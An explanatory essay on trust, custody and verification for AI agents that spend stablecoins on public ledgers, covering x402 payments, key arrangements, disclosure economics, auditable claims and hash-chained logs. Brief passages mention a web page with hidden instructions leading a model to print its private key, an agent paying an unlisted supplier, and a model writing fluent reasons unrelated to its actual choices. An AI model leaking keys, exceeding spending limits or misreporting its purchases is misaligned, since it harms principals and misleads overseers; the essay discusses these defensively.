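# Trust and Verifiability for Autonomous Agents That Hold Money on Public Ledgers

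## How software agents hold and spend money on public ledgers

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that runs it and lets it act, such as a web browser, a code editor or, increasingly, a wallet. Many agents that can spend money do so on public ledgers, which are shared records of transactions that anyone can read and no single party can rewrite. Software can open an account on such a ledger without a bank or proof of identity. It can then pay a few cents for a web page or a few hundred dollars for computing time without needing a person's approval. The person or group whose money it is, called the principal, relies on software that acts faster than anyone can watch, and mistaken payments usually can't be reversed. Whether that reliance makes sense depends partly on basic cryptography and partly on who controls each part of the agent.

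### Keys, transactions and ledgers

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits. Its fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Brute force would take about $2^{128}$ attempts.

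A digital signature ties a message to a private key, which is a very large, secret random number $k$. Software computes a public key $K$ from $k$, and nobody knows a practical way to get from $K$ back to $k$. To sign a message $m$, software combines $k$ and $m$ into a signature $s$. Anyone who has $K$, $m$ and $s$ can then check that the signer had $k$ and signed exactly this $m$. If even one digit of an amount in the message is changed, the check fails. A valid signature therefore proves that someone or something used the key, but not who it was or why they used it.

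An address is the public identifier of an account. On Ethereum and the many ledgers that copy its design, an ordinary account's address is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key. It does not have to be registered under a name. Anyone who has the private key controls the account, including a thief with a copy, and if every copy is lost, nobody can move the money.

A transaction is a signed instruction, typically to move money from one address to another. It carries a serial number so that nobody can submit it twice. On a public ledger, many computers each keep a copy of the record, check the signature and balance behind every new transaction, and use a shared procedure to agree on the order of transactions. Most public ledgers are blockchains, which group transactions into blocks that each contain the hash of the previous block.

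These ledgers can also store programs called smart contracts, which hold funds and apply their rules automatically. For example, a smart contract might release money only when two of three named keys have signed. Most stablecoins are also smart contracts. A dollar stablecoin is a token that should stay worth one dollar because its issuer promises to redeem it for one, and its contract keeps a table of balances. To pay someone, the holder signs an instruction that lowers the holder's balance and raises the recipient's. The most important stablecoin for agents is USDC, issued by the company Circle.

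Once a payment on a public ledger has settled, usually nobody can reverse it. A bank can correct its own books, and a card network can take money back from a merchant, but no party on a public ledger has that general power over other people's accounts. The money comes back only if the recipient signs a new transaction. There are limited exceptions. A smart contract can hold a payment until delivery, and Circle can freeze USDC at a given address, though freezing the money does not return it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic research group IC3 (the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts), lists irreversibility among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI. *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a study by Visa and the data firm Artemis, notes that card disputes assume one clear order placed at human speed, and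 that there is no settled way to reverse a wrong payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

### The parts of an agent

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes five parties to an agent's payment: the principal, the agent, the model or tool provider, the wallet operator and the counterparty (whoever the agent pays or contracts with). The agent itself also needs to be divided into its components.

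The agent's model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and it cannot connect to a ledger by itself. The harness is ordinary software that calls the model, looks in the output for requests to use a tool, carries them out, feeds the results back and usually writes the log. The private key is used to sign payments. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and controls its computers, and may be the principal or a contractor the principal has hired.

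A purchase over the x402 payment protocol shows how the parts work together. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025 and named it after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that engineers reserved in the 1990s but left unused for decades. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes the steps. The buyer's software requests a resource, such as a file of weather data, and the seller's server returns code 402 with a price. The buyer's software then resends the request with a signed payment authorization. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the authorization, submits the payment to the ledger and pays the ledger's fee.

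In an agent, the model only produces the text of an instruction to buy. The harness turns that text into a transaction, signs it with the key, and submits it to the ledger. A ten-line script could make the same purchase without a model, and the ledger record would be the same.

### Who can move the money

Operators arrange the key in different ways, and the list of people who could empty the account changes with the arrangement.

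Many setups keep the private key away from the agent. The harness sends a payment request to a wallet service, which signs the transaction. *Wallet setup*, from the documentation of Base, a ledger that Coinbase incubated, describes one such wallet. The user signs in with a one-time code from an email, and the agent requests transactions without ever seeing the key, which stays in Coinbase's infrastructure. In the variant that Circle's *Agent wallets* describes, the key is made up of shares that the agent never sees, and the user can set daily or monthly spending limits and a list of permitted addresses. With such wallets, the agent can move money up to whatever limits the service enforces. So can anyone who gets into the user's account, which for Coinbase may require only access to the user's email. A service that holds a complete key could also move the money on its own. Circle says its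 users retain custody, and if that is accurate, Circle should not be able to sign without them.

An operator can instead hold the key, often in a file on the server where the harness runs. This arrangement is the simplest to build but gives the least protection against the operator, who can pay any sum to any address at any time, with or without the model. An employee with access to the server can do the same, and so can an intruder, since a copied key works from any computer. If the harness leaves the key where the model can read it, an attacker may not need to break in, because a web page with hidden instructions could lead the model to print the key.

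The last option is to keep the key inside protected hardware, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter what is inside. The program generates the key inside this hardware and never releases it. The operator can switch the machine off, which may leave the money stuck, but cannot extract the key. Control of the money then depends on whose requests the program accepts, what it refuses, and who may replace it with a new version.

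Commercial products mix these arrangements. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents* relays Coinbase's statement that the wallets' keys sit in protected hardware, apart from the model's prompts. The hardware makes the key hard to steal, but a user opens the wallet with an emailed code, so anyone who can sign in can use the key without stealing it.

### What a wallet adds to an agent's autonomy

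Coinbase announced Agentic Wallets on February 11, 2026 as a quick way to let agents spend, earn and trade autonomously, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Such claims are common in the industry. The IC3 survey, first published in June 2026, lists among its misconceptions and half-truths the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and survive on its own.

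Allen and colleagues trace the confusion to two uses of the word "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on its own perception, learning and experience rather than merely following fixed rules. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous when outsiders cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Current agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but often lack execution autonomy, because an administrator can turn off the server.

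A wallet does not make the model more capable or prevent the operator from shutting the agent down. It automates payments and trades, so the agent can make them without waiting for a person to approve each step. According to the survey, this automation does not require a blockchain, since agents already reach conventional financial systems through programming interfaces. The survey accepts the narrower claim that public ledgers can offer neutrality and resistance to censorship, so that a payment from an agent is treated the same as a payment from a human.

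The argument is somewhat more credible because several of the survey's authors work for blockchain companies, and its conclusion does not help sell wallets. The argument covers only wallets, however. The same survey warns that agents combined with decentralized infrastructure could become unstoppable, so execution autonomy is possible in principle, but it would depend on where the agent runs and who can switch it off. Anyone who trusts an ordinary agent on an ordinary server with money must also trust its operator.

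### How much agents spend

The most widely repeated figure for agent payments comes from Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the company had counted over 138 million x402 payments on Base in all, compared with roughly 1,500 a year or so earlier, in the middle of 2025. BTC-Echo's *USDC im Aufwind?* traces the figure to Chainalysis's *Geography of Crypto Report 2026*. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. Around 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked for this purpose received another deposit within 30 days.

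Coinbase's figures are of the same order of magnitude. Forkast, covering the company's second quarter of 2026, reports over 160 million x402 payments in a year and says more than 90% of agents' stablecoin volume is on Base. In Coinbase's *Q2 26 Earnings AMA Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Brian Armstrong lists AI agents that create wallets among the users of the company's systems, along with banks and payment firms.

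The sums involved are small. Hodge found 198.9 million x402 settlements on the ledgers Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in all, or 26 cents each on average. USDC accounted for 99.6% of that value. Visa and Artemis excluded payments that they identified as tests or as wash trades, in which a party in effect trades with itself. That left $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions up to April 21, 2026, or about 14 cents each. The totals differ because the analysts cover different ledgers and dates and filter payments differently, so they don't form a single growth curve.

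These counts don't measure how many payments agents decided to make. Chainalysis studied x402 because the protocol was designed for commerce between agents, but it doesn't require an agent to be involved. Scheduled jobs, load tests and people paying themselves produce the same kind of record.

Hodge tried to estimate how much of the commerce came from agents. Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.62 million of likely commerce. Hodge then applied two tests. The permissive one counted a payer as an agent if its payments went through a facilitator, averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of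 the likely commerce (roughly $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (roughly $150,000) under the stricter one.

Those percentages depend heavily on the assumption that agents shop around while scripts pay the same price repeatedly. Hodge concedes that the method may undercount agents, since one that does a single job and always buys from the same supplier would look like a script. A script that buys several services at different prices could also be mistaken for an agent. The range is a reasonable guess from indirect signs, and better ledger data would not settle which payers are agents, because the buying decision happens off the ledger.

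### A cooperative and its purchasing agent

In this invented case, a small cooperative needs data and computing time but does not want a member to approve every purchase, so it hires a software firm to run an agent that buys both. The cooperative is the principal. The firm is the operator and keeps the agent's private key on its own server.

At the start of March, the agent's address holds 10,000 dollar stablecoins that belong to the cooperative. The agent may buy only from suppliers on the cooperative's approved list, and it may spend at most 200 a day. At the end of each month, it publishes a report of what it bought. The March report lists the date, supplier, amount and purpose of 40 payments, which total 3,600.

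## Trust, trustworthiness and claims that can be checked

The cooperative has given a piece of software, and the firm that runs it, access to 10,000 dollars. In everyday speech, it trusts both. Philosophers and economists divide trust into several narrower ideas, which is useful here because evidence bears much more directly on some of them than on others.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

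Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. People rely on bridges and alarm clocks without trusting them in the way they trust people. Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an essay that much of the later philosophy of trust builds on, that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them. Someone who trusts another person, however, is vulnerable to the limits of that person's good will. As a first approximation, Baier therefore defines trust as accepting vulnerability to ill will, or to a lack of good will, that is possible but not expected.

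In Baier's account, one party trusts another with a particular thing and usually allows some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because they think it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive. The cooperative trusts the firm with 10,000 stablecoins and some discretion over what data to buy. If the agent paid an unlisted supplier because that supplier's data was better, the firm would have exceeded its discretion, as the babysitter did.

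People disagree about whether an AI model can have good will toward anyone, but the cooperative doesn't have to settle that question. It can trust the people at the firm in Baier's sense and rely on the agent as it relies on a lock or a bookkeeping program. People who talk of trusting an agent with money usually mean some mixture of trust and reliance.

The political scientist Russell Hardin describes a kind of trust that doesn't require good will, which he calls trust as encapsulated interest (Hardin 2004, in *Internet Capital*). On this account, I trust you because I am confident that you value our continuing relationship, which gives you your own reason to look after my interests. The firm fits this description if it wants the cooperative's business next year. The account also suggests a limit to trust. If the firm earns 100 a month from the contract, the 10,000 in the agent's address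 is worth more than eight years of fees, so wanting to keep the customer is weak protection against theft. Hardin argues more generally that even people in ongoing relationships can't trust each other with very large sums on that basis alone.

Hardin doubted that this kind of trust could grow between people who know each other only online, since they often have no shared past, may never meet again and can disappear at any moment. Established online shops were an exception because they need repeat customers and so have a reputation to protect. Hardin thought the internet was generally good for things people can easily check but poor at securing commitments. An agent known only by its ledger address is an extreme case of the same problem.

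Trustworthiness is a property of the party being relied on, while trust is an attitude of the party doing the relying. People often trust those who don't deserve it or distrust those who do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has complained for years that public debate focuses on measuring trust and neglects trustworthiness. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), she treats honesty, competence, reliability and motivation as the evidence that matters. Other people's trust is poor evidence, as many investors in Bernard Madoff's fraud discovered, and so is the number of wallets that have paid an agent. O'Neill also thinks people usually need to know whether a particular claim is true or a particular commitment is reliable, and seldom need a verdict on someone's whole character.

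A claim is verifiable for someone if that person can get evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. Because verifiability is a property of claims rather than of the firms that make them, an honest firm may make claims that nobody can verify, and a dishonest one may leave a verifiable record of having overspent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether a person who monitors someone closely enough still counts as trusting them. The cooperative can leave that question open too, since it wants its reliance to be well founded, whether or not that reliance counts as trust.

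### What "trustless" means

Designers of public ledgers often call their systems "trustless". They mean that someone can make a payment or enter an agreement without trusting any particular person or company to carry it out, because many computers apply the same public rules. The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, the first blockchain, proposed replacing trust in financial institutions with cryptographic proof.

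Suppose the cooperative wants to prepay 500 for computing time. It could lock the money in a smart contract that releases it when two of three named keys have signed. The cooperative then no longer depends on the supplier to keep a promise of a refund, or on an escrow company not to steal the deposit. But it does depend on the contract's code having no mistakes, and on nobody having a key that can replace the code. It depends on the validators, the computers that agree on the order of transactions, to include its transactions and not to collude to rewrite the record. If one of the keys is in protected hardware, it also depends on the chip's manufacturer. It still depends on Circle to redeem the stablecoins. And since the contract cannot detect whether the supplier delivered the computing time, at least two of the three keyholders have to be honest about that.

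Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, makes this kind of inventory systematic, listing what each mechanism supports, what it assumes and what it leaves open. A signature supports the claim that a particular key signed a record. It assumes that the key was well protected and belonged to the supposed signer, and it leaves open the signer's honesty and intentions. The model is conceptual, and the paper does not test it on a working system, but listing a mechanism's assumptions is a good way to answer claims that it is "trustless".

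The exchange can still be a good one. Anyone with the skill can read the contract's code before sending money to it. An escrow company can cheat without accomplices, whereas rewriting a large ledger would take many. In a well-built system, the cooperative has therefore traded one company's promise for several dependencies that are each harder to abuse. But it still relies on trust, and in a badly built system, such as one where the supplier can secretly replace the contract's code, it has gained nothing. O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that even elaborate safeguards of any kind against betrayal must, in the end, rest on trust.

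### The argument for verification

People who want agents to prove things about themselves usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Nobody can read an agent's dispositions directly, so anyone who relies on it has to infer them from evidence.
2. A mistaken or dishonest payment on a public ledger is usually irreversible.
3. Strangers who deal with the agent have little recourse if it fails or cheats them.
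4. It is unwise to risk more than one can afford to lose when one can neither check the risk nor recover the loss.

A party should therefore rely on an agent only for what it can check or be compensated for, apart from a sum it can afford to lose.

While the firm holds the key, the cooperative could lose the whole 10,000 at any moment, and the daily limit of 200 is only a promise. If a wallet service outside the firm's control enforced the limit, and the cooperative compared the ledger with its supplier list once a month, it could lose at most 31 × 200 = 6,200 before noticing. A weekly check would reduce that to 1,400. If the firm had also locked up 1,400 as a bond that the cooperative could claim, the cooperative could rely on the agent without having to judge its character.

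The premise about dispositions is also true of people. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a fraud fails if everyone can see through it. Agents are in one respect easier to study than people, since a tester can run the same version thousands of times on the same task and count the failures. But the result applies only to that version, with those instructions, in situations like the test, and the operator can change the model or its instructions overnight without changing the address. The premise is therefore true of agents in a weaker form. Testing can give a useful estimate of how often an agent fails, but anyone relying on the agent also needs to know that the one holding the money is the one that was tested.

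The loss from an irreversible payment can sometimes be recovered. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the ledger won't undo the transfer, but the supplier may send the money back or the firm may repay the cooperative from its own funds. A mistaken payment of 14 cents, about the average in Visa and Artemis's data, doesn't need to be reversed. Irreversibility matters more when a single payment is large, or when a fault repeats thousands of times before anyone checks.

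People's recourse varies even more. The cooperative has a contract with a firm whose name and address it knows, and could sue that firm. A supplier that the agent pays in advance hardly needs recourse against the agent, just as Hardin notes that online shops don't need to trust customers who pay before delivery. Someone who lends to an anonymous agent, or pays it in advance for work, knows only its ledger address. The argument is strongest for that person and fairly weak for a principal who can sue a solvent operator.

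The premise about prudence only limits how much to risk; it doesn't forbid relying on anything unproven, which would make ordinary life impossible. O'Neill points out that people drink tap water and share roads with imperfect drivers, and that trust is needed precisely because no guarantee is complete. Checking also costs money. If a person's time costs 30 an hour, spending two minutes checking a ten-cent payment costs ten times the payment. It would make more sense to check every large payment and a sample of the small ones. I think the argument holds up as a rule for setting how much to risk.

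### Where checking runs out

The most obvious objection is that verification covers only an agent's past actions, but people rely on it for future ones. O'Neill says that examples of trustworthy action could not, even in principle, show that someone is generally trustworthy. A short record also establishes little statistically. Suppose that all 40 of the agent's March payments were proper, and that each payment has the same independent chance *p* of being improper. The probability of 40 proper payments in a row is $(1-p)^{40}$, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 7.2%. So at the usual statistical standard, those 40 payments can't rule out an agent that makes one improper payment in fourteen. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 proper payments in a row.

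Even this assumes that the chance stays the same, but an operator planning a theft could behave perfectly until the balance was worth taking. The best response is to verify something other than conduct, such as a spending limit that a wallet service enforces. The limit will apply to tomorrow's payments whatever the agent is disposed to do, and the cooperative can check today that it is in place and who can remove it. Past records are still useful for settling accounts, deciding whether to renew a contract and catching a fault early.

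Another objection is that every check depends on a further one. If an auditor examines the agent's records, someone has to vouch for the auditor, and the problem is worse if the auditor is itself an AI agent. Brömme says that an audit agent's finding is a claim and needs the same scrutiny as the records behind it. O'Neill thinks there is no complete answer to the old question of who guards the guardians.

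The regress is real, but a check can be useful without being final. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm and the supplier keep separate records of the same sale, and each would falsify its record with probability 5%. If they act independently, both records are false only 0.25% of the time, and the lie would go unnoticed only if the false records matched. If the firm secretly owns the supplier, the second record adds nothing. This is why auditors ask who controls each record before they ask how many there are. The cooperative can reasonably stop checking when a successful lie would need help from people who have no reason to give it.

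O'Neill's third worry, about transparency, is harder to dismiss. People who know that everything they write will be public may distort the truth or keep to bland statements, so a demand for openness can produce more deception. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), adds what he calls the epistemic intrusion argument, that experts who have to justify themselves to non-experts may stop acting on reasons that non-experts can't follow. The demand then changes what the experts do as well as what they report. His main example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely by how little they spent on running costs. Charities responded by cutting staff and infrastructure so far that it damaged their work.

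The cooperative could easily make the same mistake. If it judged the agent by the average price in the monthly report, the firm would have a reason to set the agent up to buy cheap data, even when better data would save money later. If it demanded a written reason for every purchase, the model could supply 40 fluent paragraphs that had little to do with why it made the purchases. Neither the average price nor the written reasons would show much about whether the cooperative's money was safe.

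But both philosophers leave room for checks. Nguyen thinks surveillance is most justified where corruption is likely and the overseers are careful, and least justified where skilled, well-meaning people answer to overseers who don't understand the work. O'Neill objects to floods of information. She thinks people place trust well when they can trace specific claims to particular sources and run some checks on them. The claim that a payment went to a listed supplier is of this kind, and checking it takes no expertise in data. Judging whether the data was worth buying does take expertise, and the cooperative would do better to ask an expert than to turn that judgment into a score.

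### Cheap talk and proof

If an operator can freely say anything about its agent, customers have to decide how much to believe. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is free to make and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982, and a simple version of it applies to an operator and its customer.

Let θ be the share of its budget, between 0 and 1, that a customer would want to entrust to the agent if the customer knew everything the operator knows. The customer knows only that every value of θ is equally likely. The operator would like the customer to entrust a bit more, θ + *b*, and each side is worse off the further the actual share is from its own ideal. Suppose the operator can send one of two messages, "low" or "high", and sends "low" when θ is below some cutoff *a*. The customer then entrusts the average of the range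 that the message indicates, which is *a*/2 for "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "high".

For the messages to mean anything, an operator exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between them, so its ideal share *a* + *b* must lie halfway between the customer's two responses. This gives

$$a + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

If *b* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the customer learns only whether θ is above or below 0.3. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the cutoff is zero and no message carries any information. The problem is worse with many operators, because they want every customer to entrust as much as possible whatever the agent's quality. They all announce that their agent is safe, so the customer learns nothing from the announcements.

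*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studies sellers who can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can verify any statement after the sale and hold the seller to it. Suppose a monopolist sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and labels one "at least six apples". A sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that the seller's disclosure allows, the seller does best to disclose everything. Economists call this process unravelling. Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently in the same year.

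Suppose three operators offer agents that lose 1%, 5% and 20% of the money they handle, and each operator can prove its agent's rate for free. A customer with 1,000 to entrust knows the three rates but not which agent has which, and demands a discount equal to the loss it expects. If no operator discloses its rate, the customer expects the average loss of 8.67% and demands a discount of about 87 from each. The operator of the 1% agent can cut its discount to 10 by proving its rate, so it does. The remaining two agents lose 12.5% on average, so the customer demands 125 from each, and the operator of the 5% agent proves its rate to cut its discount to 50. Everyone can then infer the last agent's 20% rate from its operator's silence, so all three rates become known without a law requiring disclosure.

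The result depends on proof being free. If proof costs 160, perhaps because the operator has to hire an auditor, the operator of the 5% agent stays silent. Even if customers took silence as the sign of a 20% agent and demanded a discount of 200, proving its rate would save it only 150. Customers who understand this will expect silent agents to lose at most 12.5% on average, and will demand no more than 125. The operator of the 1% agent could then save at most 115 by paying 160, so it also stays silent, and customers are back to demanding 87 from everyone, including the 1% agent, whose expected loss is only 10. If a customer entrusted 10,000 and the audit still cost 160, the savings would be ten times as large and unravelling would work again. Expensive proof therefore makes sense for agents that handle large sums, and much less sense for those that spend a few dollars a month.

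Proof may also be unavailable. In 1985 Ronald Dye modelled a market where outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or simply has no news. Suppose that each of the three operators has only a 50% chance of having usable evidence, because the agent may be new or its records may be lost. Operators of 1% and 5% agents disclose when they can. The silent group then contains half of the 1% agents, half of the 5% agents and all of the 20% agents, and its average loss rate is

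$$\frac{0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 5\% + 1 \times 20\%}{0.5 + 0.5 + 1} = 11.5\%.$$

The operator of a 20% agent can now pass for an honest operator who has no evidence to show, so its discount falls from 200 to 115. If 90% of operators had evidence, the figure for silent operators would rise to about 17%. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds a related weakness in that unravelling stops when the buyer is unsure what the seller's own quality test revealed.

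How much an operator's silence should worry customers depends on what the operator could have shown them. An operator that withholds its agent's payment record deserves suspicion if the platform automatically gives every agent a free, readable one. Where such records are rare, a missing record is only weak evidence of dishonesty, and treating every silent operator as a cheat would shut out honest newcomers.

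Grossman also considers quality that is too expensive to describe or verify. A car buyer can't inspect the workmanship but can easily see whether the car breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can substitute for proof. An operator that can't prove its agent's judgement could likewise promise to refund any payment the agent makes to an unlisted supplier. Refusing to make that promise would then be informative for the same reason that an unlabelled box is. This works only if customers can tell whether such a payment happened and the operator can be made to pay the refund.

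### What makes a claim auditable

All of this assumes a definite claim to prove. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no agreed meaning. The claim "our agent is safe" has the same problem, because "safe" has no agreed meaning either.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version; the actions and period covered; the required records, which must be obtainable from named writers; and the decision rule. All four must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict, so that neither side can adjust the test to suit the evidence. The writers matter because a record's credibility depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

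The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements, in which a professional examines something other than past financial statements and gives a conclusion on it. Before accepting such work, the professional asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence. They borrow only this structure. Their verdicts are not professional opinions, and they leave out three questions that an auditor of a real agent would have to answer: how large an error has to be to matter, how to sample, and how independent the auditor must be.

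For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, the verdict can come out in three ways:

- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that at least one genuine action in scope broke the policy. If the violation consists in something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported**, if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy.
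- **Undecidable** in all other cases, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing.

Their worked case concerns a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email went out after somebody clicked a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals had a complete log with no approval for that email, which contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour had been lost. No approval appears anywhere, but one may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable rather than a violation. The case is useful for distinguishing a chat confirmation from a recorded approval, and a missing approval from a missing log. However, it was invented for teaching, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether auditors using the method reach better verdicts.

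The verdicts deliberately require more evidence to support a claim than to contradict it. One bad action is enough to contradict a claim, but support requires some assurance that no bad action is missing from the records. Zhao and colleagues prove that an operator's own log cannot provide that assurance by itself.

The software firm might tell the cooperative, "Our agent only pays approved suppliers." That leaves unclear which list of suppliers the firm means, whether a supplier added yesterday counts as approved for a payment made last week, and where anyone could check. A version an auditor could use might read as follows.

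| Element | The firm's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Supplier policy, version 2: every payment must go to a ledger address that was on the cooperative's approved list at the time of payment |
| Actions and period | Every transfer of stablecoins out of the agent's address from 1 to 31 March, in Coordinated Universal Time |
| Records and writers | The transfers on the public ledger, recorded by its validators; the approved list with the date of every change, kept by the cooperative's treasurer; a confirmation from each supplier of its own address |
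| Decision rule | Contradicted if any transfer went to an address that was not on the list at that time, provided the list is complete for that date; supported if the ledger history covers every transfer in the period and every recipient was on the list and confirmed by its supplier; otherwise undecidable |

Whether a payment followed the policy depends on which suppliers were approved when the agent made it. If the agent paid a data supplier on 17 March and the treasurer added that supplier on 18 March, the payment broke the policy, even though the supplier appears on today's list. If the treasurer overwrote the old list and nobody has a copy, an auditor can't determine whether the payment was allowed. The firm also has a reason to keep its own copy of each version, because a cooperative that regretted a purchase could otherwise quietly delete the supplier from the list and blame the agent.

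The rewritten claim is narrower than the sentence it replaces. It covers one address in one month, so it excludes any payment the agent made from another address. The limit of 200 a day needs a separate claim. Even if the claim is supported, the cooperative might still be paying too much, because a supplier could be on the list, confirm its address and deliver exactly what the agent ordered while secretly belonging to the firm.

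## Tamper-evident records

An auditor who checks the firm's March claim in April has to use files that somebody could have edited since. The firm can't alter the payments recorded on the public ledger, but the ledger leaves out much of what the auditor wants to know. Suppose the agent logs, for each of its 40 payments, the supplier, the price it paid and the lowest price any listed supplier had quoted. If it once paid 85 when another supplier had quoted 60, the firm might want to change the 60 to 85 before the audit, and an ordinary file would show no trace of the change.

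A record is tamper-proof if nobody can alter it, and tamper-evident if anyone who checks it can detect an alteration. Cryptography provides only tamper evidence. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. People use the terms loosely, however. In *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*, Kelsey and Schneier (1999) call cryptographically protected logs tamperproof.

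### Hash chains

Scientists who may need to prove when they had an idea write it in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and leave no page blank, because a page added later would leave marks. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a digital equivalent. A client sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which never sees the document. The service returns a signed certificate that includes information from the previous certificate. The service can't later insert a document into last week's sequence, because other clients already hold last week's certificates, and none of them contains the new document's hash.

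A log can link its own entries in the same way. Let $e_i$ be the *i*-th entry, $H$ a hash function and $\|$ the joining of two pieces of data end to end. Each link is then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. A link depends on its own entry and, through the previous link, on every earlier entry.

This example replaces SHA-256 with a toy hash that can be computed by hand. Each log entry is just the lowest quote, and $H$ multiplies the previous link by 37, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 0.

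| Entry | Lowest quote | Link | Quote after the edit | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 090 | 90 | 090 |
| 2 | 60 | 390 | 85 | 415 |
| 3 | 75 | 505 | 75 | 430 |

The second link was 390, from 37 × 90 + 60 = 3,390. After the edit, the sum is 3,415 and the link becomes 415. The third link changes too, even though the third entry is the same, and in the full log all 39 links from the second onward would change. Someone who had noted only the last link could detect the edit by recomputing the chain.

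The toy function is too weak for real use because a forger could also change the third quote from 75 to 150, which brings the third link back to 505 and hides the edit from that link on. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change.

Computing a hash chain takes no secret, so an intruder on the firm's server could recompute the links as easily as the firm could. Schneier and Kelsey added a key that changes after each entry, a scheme they published in journal form as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the newest link, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 25 finds only the key for entry 26 and can't reverse the hash to recover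 earlier keys. The intruder can delete the first 25 entries but can't forge replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the tampering at the next contact.

Nothing protects the entries from 26 onward, because the intruder now controls what the machine writes. The method also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. A firm that secretly kept the starting key could rewrite the whole log, so the method protects the firm from intruders much better than it protects the cooperative from the firm.

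### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor may have to go through all the links after it. Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that proving a single event in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a chain. Their prototype used a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, and needed only 3 KB.

To build the tree, software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which is called the root. For four entries, the root is

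$$H\big(\,H(H(e_1)\,\|\,H(e_2))\;\|\;H(H(e_3)\,\|\,H(e_4))\,\big).$$

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether $e_3$ is in the log. The firm supplies $e_3$, the hash of $e_4$, and the combined hash of the first pair. The auditor hashes $e_3$, joins the result with the hash of $e_4$ and hashes again, then does the same with the combined hash of the first pair. If the result equals the root, $e_3$ is in the log. The two supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

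Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. With the 40 March entries, the proof has at most 6 hashes (192 bytes), and with a million entries it has 20 (640 bytes).

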